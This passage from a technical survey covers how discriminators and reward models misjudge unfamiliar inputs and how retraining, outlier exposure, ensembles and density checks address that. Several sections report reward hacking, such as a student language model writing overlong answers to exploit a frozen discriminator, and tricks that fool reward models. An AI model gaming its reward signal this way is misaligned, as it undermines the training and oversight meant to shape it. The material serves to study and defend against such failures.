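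For the comparison, Chi and colleagues froze the student after the first pass and trained a discriminator against its answers for two passes. They then froze the discriminator and trained the student on its scores. After about 300 steps, the student wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens, far longer than GPT-5-Chat's average of 329 on the main test set. They found no sign of this reward hacking during the rest of training when the discriminator kept updating.

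The frozen discriminator was probably trained on few very long answers. Students trained only to reproduce GPT-5-Chat's answers averaged about 320 tokens, close to the teacher's average, so length would rarely have distinguished student answers from teacher answers in the discriminator's training data. Because the discriminator was frozen, its scores for longer answers were not corrected when the student began to write them. A discriminator that keeps updating learns from the first batch of overlong answers to score such answers lower.

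This is the clearest evidence here that retraining helps, but it comes from one comparison, and freezing was not the only difference between the two discriminators. The frozen one had trained for two passes against a single unchanging student, which may have made it overfit. Chi and colleagues also chose each model's final checkpoint partly by whether its answers were an acceptable length, so we can't tell from the published scores whether other checkpoints had a length problem.

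Training with the updated discriminator still produced milder lengthening. On the main test set, all five students wrote answers 11% to 36% longer than before training, and longer than GPT-5-Chat's. An optimal discriminator would have penalized that difference. GPT-4o nevertheless judged that the students had improved in quality. The largest student's score rose from 50.0 to 52.1, compared with 50.6 for the same model trained only to reproduce the teacher's answers and 51.7 for GPT-5-Chat.

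Retraining also worked only when the two networks were well matched. Without the discriminator's warm-up, one student scored 49.0, slightly below the 49.2 from plain copying. Replacing a discriminator of the student's own size with one more than twice as large lowered another student's score from 48.9 to 47.8. A stronger discriminator doesn't always give better rewards, much as a GAN discriminator that confidently rejects every fake gives its generator little to learn from.

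In *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Generative Reward Modelling*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) repeatedly trained a discriminator on expert answers and the language model's latest outputs, then trained the language model on the discriminator's scores. They retrained the discriminator to avoid the errors that a reward model makes on outputs unlike its original data. In a test with GPT-2, a small early language model, the outputs became short like the expert answers but made less sense than before. The discriminator evidently rewarded the form of an answer more than its content.

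With a larger model, Zhang and colleagues report better results than RLHF on 30 prompts, and they call their findings preliminary. Their RLHF baseline used a ready-made reward model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retraining.

Wu and colleagues give the retrained judge a narrower task. Their generator writes a short biography, and a second language model, the critic, picks out one claim that is probably wrong. An outside program then checks that claim against Wikipedia. The critic is rewarded if the claim is wrong, and the generator is rewarded if it isn't. The table gives their results for four-sentence biographies written by Qwen3-8B. It includes results from training with ArmoRM, a fixed general-purpose reward model, and with a method that checks every claim.

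| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.65 | 5.53 | 0.696 |
| ArmoRM's scores | 12.96 | 6.86 | 0.654 |
| Checking every fact | 13.31 | 3.63 | 0.786 |
| Retrained critic | 13.14 | 3.37 | 0.796 |

Training on ArmoRM's scores added more errors than correct facts, which can happen when a model is optimized for an imperfect proxy for accuracy. The effect wasn't consistent, since the same training raised the share of correct facts in eight-sentence biographies from 0.653 to 0.723. The critic did better in both cases. Wu and colleagues also report that updated critics outperformed fixed ones. The outside check may explain much of the critic's success, because it prevents the critic from being rewarded for reporting errors that don't exist.

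### Where retraining corrects the score

Retraining works because optimization concentrates the reward model's errors among high-scoring answers, where people can find them. In the first example, 100 answers chosen at random would include about one unfamiliar answer, while 100 answers that scored above 4 would include about 97. Labeling those high-scoring answers and training on them would quickly lower the scores of overrated answers. But they include none of the unfamiliar answers that scored below 0, some of which may be excellent. The model that generates answers is trained to produce high-scoring ones, so it would rarely produce these, and their scores would stay wrong.

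In adversarial distillation, the teacher's answers fill part of this gap, because the discriminator learns to raise their scores. Its scores for answers that neither model writes remain unconstrained. By the end of training, the discriminator has adapted to the answers that one student wrote during training, and a different student could write answers unlike any it was trained on.

Even on that path, the discriminator always lags slightly behind the student. Ma and colleagues repeated Chi and colleagues' method and measured, just before each update, how often the discriminator scored the teacher's answer above the student's newest one. In one run of 748 updates, the rate fell below 50% six times, with a low of 41%. A weak discriminator facing a good student would be right about half the time, so rates below that suggest the student had briefly learned to exploit the discriminator.

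Retraining on only the latest answers also lets a discriminator forget past flaws, as GAN discriminators do. Ma and colleagues describe a student that shifts from making things up to refusing to answer. The discriminator then gets little training on made-up answers, and the student can return to them. To prevent this, Ma and colleagues fill half of each discriminator batch with stored comparisons from earlier in training. Kostrikov and colleagues had similarly trained an imitation learning discriminator on a mixture of all the learner's past behavior.

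Stored answers from earlier students also make the reward less sensitive to sudden changes in the current student. Suppose the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the current student does the reverse. An optimal discriminator then scores A higher than B by log 16 ≈ 2.77. If earlier students gave each answer half the time and supply half of the rejected answers, the gap shrinks to about 2.01. The reward still favours A, but less strongly.

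The change raised average quality ratings by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points over Chi and colleagues' method, across two students and three judging models. In the run described above, it reduced the dips below 50% from six to one. But the store held only about the last 16 steps of training, so it could do little about flaws that had disappeared hundreds of steps earlier. A longer memory also doesn't add examples of answers that no version of the student has given.

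The labels also limit what retraining can correct. Chi and colleagues need no human judgments because they always label the answer from the teacher, GPT-5-Chat, as the better one. If the student writes a better answer, the discriminator still learns to score it lower. Ordinary RLHF avoids this by asking people which answer is better, but retraining the reward model requires new human judgments in every round. Zhang and colleagues proposed their method partly to avoid collecting them.

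Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Fake it till You Make it*, train an image reward model to separate 500 chosen images from a generator's output, and retrain it in each round. They also add the generator's highest-scoring images to the training set as positive examples, with lower labels for lower-ranked images. This enlarges a small dataset, and higher-scoring images did rate better on several standard measures. But if the reward model overrates an image, this step can add that image as a positive example, which could make the error worse.

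Another approach is to look for answers that the reward model overrates before the main training starts. Bukharin and colleagues add the answers their search model finds to the reward model's training data, and report that RLHF becomes more stable. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested adversarially trained reward models on two Llama models. The resulting language models stayed closer to their starting point, and a language-model judge preferred their answers. This preference is evidence that the models did not stay close simply because they learned less from the reward. Stronger adversarial training kept the models closer still, with no statistically significant difference in how often the judge preferred them.

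## Training a discriminator to reject unfamiliar inputs

Retraining a discriminator on current generator outputs corrects its scores only for inputs that a generator produces. A generator may never produce a black rectangle, so the discriminator will reliably reject one only if something else in its training rewards it for doing so. The most direct fix is to add a third source of training data, such as random noise, and label it "not real" along with the fakes.

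### A third source of training data

Suppose that half of the discriminator's examples are still real. In the other half, a share λ comes from the new source, which has density u, and the rest comes from the generator. If we write p for the real density and g for the generator's, the best score at each input becomes

D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + (1 − λ)g(x) + λu(x))

Wherever u is positive and p is zero, the best score is 0, whatever the generator does there. The best score is never 0/0 for an input that the new source can produce.

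In the earlier one-dimensional example, the real distribution has a standard deviation of 1 and the generator's has a standard deviation of 0.9. Suppose 1% of the "not real" examples are noise spread evenly between −20 and 20, with a density of 1/40. At x = 10, the noise adds 0.01 × 1/40 = 0.00025 to the denominator, while the real density is only 8 × 10⁻²³.

| x | Best score without noise | Best score with 1% noise |
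|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.474 | 0.476 |
| 2 | 0.590 | 0.591 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 0.99999 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 25 | above 0.99999 | above 0.99999 |

The noise barely changes the scores where real data are common. It lowers the score below 0.5 only beyond about 3.8, where about one real sample in 6,400 falls. At x = 25, outside the range of the noise, the best score is almost 1 again.

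Noise also gives these scores a meaningful effect on the loss. If the discriminator scored everything beyond 10 at 0.5, V would fall by only about 10⁻²³ without noise. With noise, one in 200 of the "not real" examples lies beyond 10, so the same mistake lowers V by about 0.0035. A trained network wouldn't output a score as small as 3 × 10⁻¹⁹, but it would learn to reject those inputs.

This works in one dimension because a few hundred noise samples leave no large gaps between −20 and 20, but a house-number image has 3,072 values. If we draw each value uniformly between −1 and 1, the chance that they all land in the darkest tenth of the range is 10⁻³⁰⁷², so training would never include an image that is even roughly black. Almost every sample looks like television static and has a length between 31 and 33, while the black image has a length of about 55. The formula still gives the black image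 a score of 0 because the noise has positive density there. But no training example comes near it, so its actual score again depends on how the network generalizes.

In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) distorted familiar images with noise and trained a classifier to treat the results as unfamiliar. The classifier quickly memorized the noise pattern and became no better at detecting other kinds of unfamiliar images.

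### Real images as outliers

Hendrycks and colleagues had much more success with a large, varied collection of real images, an approach they call outlier exposure. They started with classifiers that sort images into classes, and trained them further with a new loss:

loss = usual loss on familiar images + 0.5 × loss on outliers

The outlier loss is lowest when the classifier gives every class the same probability. After training, a user can treat an image as unfamiliar if even its most probable class has a low probability.

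Hendrycks and colleagues took the outliers for their house-number and CIFAR photograph classifiers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web pictures, after removing the CIFAR images. They then tested the classifiers on kinds of unfamiliar image that they had kept out of training. The table gives the share of familiar images that a classifier wrongly flags when its cutoff is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

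| Familiar images | Before outlier exposure | After |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes) | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Places365 (photographs of scenes) | 63.5% | 28.2% |

The outliers used in training didn't have to resemble the test images. The house-number classifier's outliers were ordinary web pictures, yet its false alarm rate fell from 11.4% to 0.3% on icons such as emojis, and from 5.4% to zero on Gaussian noise. This makes it more plausible that a discriminator could learn to reject the black rectangle, though none of the classifier's nine test sets consisted of plain colors.

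The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. When the outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier came from only 10 classes of CIFAR-100, the area under the precision-recall curve, a summary measure of detection, was 78.5%. With 30 classes it rose to 85.1%, and further classes added almost nothing. Using 50,000 of the 80 million web pictures worked nearly as well as using more. In the text experiments, outliers that differed obviously from the familiar texts produced weaker detectors, because the network could identify them by that difference alone.

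A discriminator might benefit less than these classifiers did. Labeling outliers "fake" resembles adding a "reject" class to a classifier, and Hendrycks and colleagues found that classifiers with a reject class detected unfamiliar images less well than ordinary classifiers, even with outlier exposure. Outliers can also lower the scores of real images that they overlap with. For example, an optimal discriminator normally gives a score of 0.75 to an image with density 0.3 under the real data and 0.1 under the generator. If half of the "not real" examples are outliers, and the image has density 0.5 among them, the optimal score falls to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.05 + 0.25) = 0.5.

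More recent detectors use the same idea with artificial outliers. Hölle and colleagues insert objects into driving scenes, and Dhakal and colleagues mix features to train a detector of generated images. These mixtures lie between photographs and known fakes, so they tighten the boundary around photographs on the side facing those fakes but, like the gradient penalty, don't constrain the other side.

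### Combining outliers with generated fakes

A set of training outliers, however varied, can omit the kind that turns up later. Kong and Ramanan (2021) make this objection to outlier exposure in *OpenGAN*. They trained a network to separate familiar images (Tiny ImageNet photographs) from outliers (CIFAR-10 photographs), which it did with an AUC of 0.999. When they tested it with handwritten digits as the outliers instead, the AUC was 0.10, meaning that the network rated a digit as more familiar than a Tiny ImageNet photograph in nine comparisons out of ten.

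Kong and Ramanan therefore train a discriminator on both outliers and a generator's fakes, with an adjustable weight for each:

average of log D(familiar) + λₒ × average of log(1 − D(outlier)) + λ_G × average of log(1 − D(fake))

The generator trains to fool the discriminator, as in an ordinary GAN. In one version, both networks work with pixels. In another, they work with features from a classifier already trained on the familiar images, so the generator produces fake features instead of fake images.

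Kong and Ramanan used four datasets as outliers: CIFAR-10, house numbers, handwritten digits and street scenes. The table covers the 12 combinations in which the development and test outliers came from different datasets.

| Training data besides familiar images | Average AUC, pixels | Lowest AUC, pixels | Average AUC, features | Lowest AUC, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
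| Generated fakes | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Both | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The discriminators in the middle row come from ordinary GANs trained without outliers. Kong and Ramanan used outliers only to choose which saved checkpoint of the discriminator to keep. With this selection, the discriminator was a better detector than a classifier trained directly on the outliers.

Kong and Ramanan found that the choice of checkpoint was crucial. Neither the last checkpoint nor the one with the lowest training error worked, because a discriminator eventually loses its ability to separate familiar images from fakes as the generator improves. Olsson and colleagues' discriminators failed in a similar way once their toy generator had become perfect. The outliers used to choose a checkpoint can be quite different from those the discriminator will face later, but which outliers are used still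 affects the result. When Kong and Ramanan used CIFAR-10 photographs as the outliers to choose a checkpoint for the pixel discriminator, its AUC on handwritten digits was only 0.55.

The advantage of an ordinary discriminator disappeared when the unfamiliar objects appeared in familiar surroundings. In street photographs, Kong and Ramanan treated pixels outside the 19 labeled classes as unfamiliar, such as those showing strollers. A discriminator trained on features, with no outlier examples, had an AUC of 0.709, slightly below the 0.721 from using the original network's confidence. Training with outlier pixels but no generated fakes raised the AUC to 0.861, and adding fakes raised it to 0.885. Outlier pixels from about 50 photographs were enough to train a classifier that beat the discriminator trained without them.

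Tests that drew familiar and unfamiliar images from the same dataset also gave mixed results. In a test on house numbers, six of the ten digits were familiar and the other four were unfamiliar. The discriminator's AUC was 0.988 using features but 0.881 using pixels, about the same as the 0.886 from an ordinary classifier's confidence. Kong and Ramanan appear to have chosen checkpoints and measured performance on the same validation images, which would make these figures somewhat too high.

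Generated fakes helped most in rejecting images from quite different datasets, while rejecting unfamiliar objects in familiar scenes required real examples. Kong and Ramanan acknowledge that their method can fail if the training outliers differ too much from those that appear in use.

### Detecting poor reconstructions

Zaheer, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Old is Gold*, also found that how well a discriminator detects unfamiliar inputs depends heavily on when training stops. They trained a GAN on surveillance video of people walking and used it to flag frames with bicycles, skateboards or vehicles. The generator was an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then reconstructs it, and the discriminator scored the reconstruction. The detector's AUC varied widely even between consecutive passes through the data, and nothing in the training indicated when to stop.

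One remedy is to freeze the generator after ordinary training, then train the discriminator for 75 more steps on a new task, separating good reconstructions from bad ones.

- The good examples are real images and the current generator's reconstructions of them.
- Some of the bad examples are reconstructions by an old copy of the generator, saved after its first pass through the data.
- The rest are artificial anomalies. Zaheer and colleagues average two of the old copy's reconstructions, which gives an image with odd shapes and shadows, and then run the result through the current generator.

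The AUC rose from 92.9% to 98.1%, and the results stayed steady regardless of when the first stage of training stopped. Without the artificial anomalies, the AUC was 95.1%. When the researchers included the averaged images but skipped the final run through the current generator, it fell to 88.5%, below the original 92.9%. In use, the discriminator receives only the current generator's reconstructions, so the unreconstructed averages probably trained it to detect flaws that those reconstructions don't contain.

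Training against past opponents also uses old copies of a generator, but it treats the current generator's images as fake. This method treats them as good, so the discriminator no longer has to find differences between real images and nearly perfect imitations.

This method can catch an unfamiliar input only if the generator reconstructs it badly. Zaheer and colleagues note that autoencoders sometimes reconstruct unseen images well, though their own discriminator still detected some anomalies that looked well reconstructed. A black rectangle could be hard to detect because a plain color can be easy to reproduce, as it was for one of Friedman and Weiss's generators.

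### Judging by distance from real data

A judge could also ignore the fakes and measure only how far an input is from real data. In *Skill Rating for Generative Models*, Olsson and colleagues propose this as future work but do not test it. The judge would compare inputs with real images in a feature space, and they expect its ratings to fall more steadily as a distortion gets stronger.

The choice of features matters a great deal because distance between pixels is a poor measure of familiarity. If real photographs lie at an average squared distance v from their average image, two unrelated photographs are an average squared distance of 2v apart. The average image, a gray blur, is therefore closer to most real photographs than they are to one another.

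Kong and Ramanan tested distance to the nearest real image as a baseline. On house numbers, with six familiar digits and four unfamiliar ones, its AUC was 0.534 using pixels, close to guessing, and 0.888 using features. With Tiny ImageNet as the familiar data, feature distance had an AUC of 0.994 on house numbers but only 0.715 on street scenes. This method can reject inputs from any source, including ones that no generator would make, but only if the features place them far from the real data.

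### Judging by density

A density model also learns without fakes, by estimating how probable an image is under the real distribution. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that in several cases such models gave foreign images a high density, rather than the low one we might expect. They trained Glow, a model that can compute its density exactly, on CIFAR-10 photographs and compared its results on new images in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density.

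| Training data | New images of the same kind | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Pictures of clothing | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

The first row's difference of 1.075 bits in each of 3,072 dimensions adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. The house numbers scored higher as a group, so the difference wasn't due to a few odd images. Two other types of density model behaved the same way, and stopping Glow's training earlier would not have helped. However, a model trained on house numbers did not score CIFAR-10 photographs higher than house numbers.

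For a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the effect to the means and variances of the two datasets and the shape of the model's density. A simple Gaussian shows how variance can matter. If an "image" is 3,072 independent Gaussian numbers, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the all-zero image has the highest density, about e¹⁵³⁶ times that of a typical sample. Yet it would essentially never occur, because its length is 0 and almost every sample has a length between 53 and 58. An image can therefore have a high density without being typical, and a uniform image may get a very high density because its pixel values vary so little.

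Hendrycks and colleagues found the same problem in PixelCNN++, which Olsson and colleagues had also included in their tournament. After training on CIFAR-10, the model had an AUC of only 0.16 at detecting house numbers. They then trained it further on pairs of one familiar image and one outlier, penalizing it unless it gave the familiar image a higher probability by a set margin. This raised the AUC to 0.76, but a threshold that caught 95% of the house numbers still flagged 87% of the CIFAR-10 photographs.

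### Checking familiarity before using the score

Another option is to leave the discriminator unchanged and screen out unfamiliar inputs with a separate check before using its score. If an input fails the check, the system abstains. An input can be familiar to a GAN discriminator because it resembles either the real data or the fakes, so a check trained only on real images would also reject fakes that the discriminator could have judged well.

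Amigo, Bui and Marks (2021), in *Cascade Watchdog*, built a check with two stages. They trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits and rejected any image that it reconstructed with too large an error. They then trained a classifier to catch what got through:

1. Train a second network to turn each digit into an altered image whose reconstruction error is close to the autoencoder's cutoff.
2. Label the original digits familiar and the altered images unfamiliar.
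3. Train the classifier to separate the two groups, and apply it only to inputs that the autoencoder has accepted.

The autoencoder caught 9,347 of 10,000 pictures of clothing. Of the remaining 653, the classifier caught about 40% on average over ten training runs, without rejecting any of the 10,000 test digits. With a stricter cutoff, it caught 77% but also rejected about 3% of the digits. The pictures that passed both stages tended to have angles, ovals and strokes like those of handwriting.

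Clothing is easy to tell from digits, so this is a mild test. Amigo and colleagues designed the first stage for inputs far from the familiar data and the second for those just outside it. Fakes from a new generator could be harder to reject than either kind if they reconstruct as well as photographs do. The check would then pass them to a discriminator that has never trained on anything like them.

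### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble of discriminators can check whether an input is familiar without a separate network. The discriminators are trained on the same real data, which determines their scores for inputs close to it. For inputs far from that data, the scores depend on each discriminator's generator and starting weights, so they can differ. The disagreement among Choi and colleagues' four discriminators suggests that the differences can be large.

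Two of the optimal discriminators in the earlier Gaussian example show how the check would work. One is for the generator that was 10% too wide, and the other is for the generator that was 10% too narrow.

| x | Logit, wide generator | Logit, narrow generator | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.01 | 0.2 |
| 10 | −8.6 | 11.6 | 1.5 | 20.2 |

Averaging the two logits at x = 10 gives a score of 0.82, so a system that used only the average would accept the input. It would reject the input if it also abstained whenever the logits differed by more than, say, 2.

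The check fails if the ensemble's members make the same mistake. If both generators were too narrow, with standard deviations of 0.9 and 0.8, both discriminators would give x = 10 a score close to 1. Detectors of generated images could have a similar problem. Yu and colleagues tested ten image-only detectors, which missed most of the fakes on average, so many of those fakes must have passed most of the detectors. An ensemble helps only on inputs where its members extrapolate differently, and we can't identify those inputs in advance from the loss.

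### Applying these methods to reward models

Reward models train on comparisons, so a third source of data must also consist of comparisons. One way is to pair a normal answer with an unfamiliar one and label the normal answer as preferred. Hendrycks and colleagues used nearly the same kind of loss for PixelCNN++. Bukharin and colleagues instead add answers that the reward model already overrates. This makes sense when another model will maximize the score, since underrated nonsense does little harm. Both approaches cover only answers similar to the ones they add, and labeling every unfamiliar answer as worse would also penalize good answers of new kinds.

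An ensemble can use the lowest of its members' scores. In the earlier example of selecting answers by score, 97% of the answers that one reward model scored above 4 were unfamiliar. The table shows what happens if four reward models must all score an answer above 4, assuming they agree on familiar answers.

| Correlation between the models' scores on unfamiliar answers | Unfamiliar share of selected answers |
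|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 71% |
| 0.8 | 90% |
| 1 | 97% |

Four independent models almost solve the problem, but a moderate correlation between them removes most of the benefit. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* gives mixed evidence on whether an ensemble would help. It reports differences between reward models trained on the same data, which should help, but if a trick such as appending a colon works on every member, the lowest score rises too.

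### Small changes that defeat the detectors

An attacker can search for a small change to an unfamiliar image that makes the detector classify it as familiar. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) tested both ordinary outlier detectors and ones designed to resist such changes. They used a repeated-step attack, like some of those that Santhanam and Grnarova tested, but aimed it at the detector itself. The attack changes each pixel value by at most 8/255 of the full range in total, so the picture looks the same to a person.

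With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, almost all of the detectors designed to resist attacks did worse than random guessing. Earlier tests had made these detectors look safer than they were. Some tests attacked the network's classification of the image instead of its familiarity score. Others allowed changes of only 1/255 or did not alter the familiar images, even though an attacker may also want to make a familiar image look unfamiliar, for instance to get a genuine photograph rejected.

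Azizmalayeri and colleagues propose a defense based on OpenGAN. They use features from a network that already resists small changes to its input, and they attack both the familiar images and the real outliers while training the discriminator. They don't attack the generated fakes, because the generator already learns to make fakes that fool the discriminator. Their outliers are photographs of food, and they choose the checkpoint using images of house numbers. They report that their detector does much better under attack than earlier ones on eight other datasets.

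Their two-dimensional example shows that the two kinds of protection conflict where familiar points and outliers lie close together. Attacking the familiar points during training widened the region that the discriminator accepts, so that slightly altered familiar points still passed. Attacking the outliers tightened that region wherever outliers were nearby, so that altered outliers were rejected.
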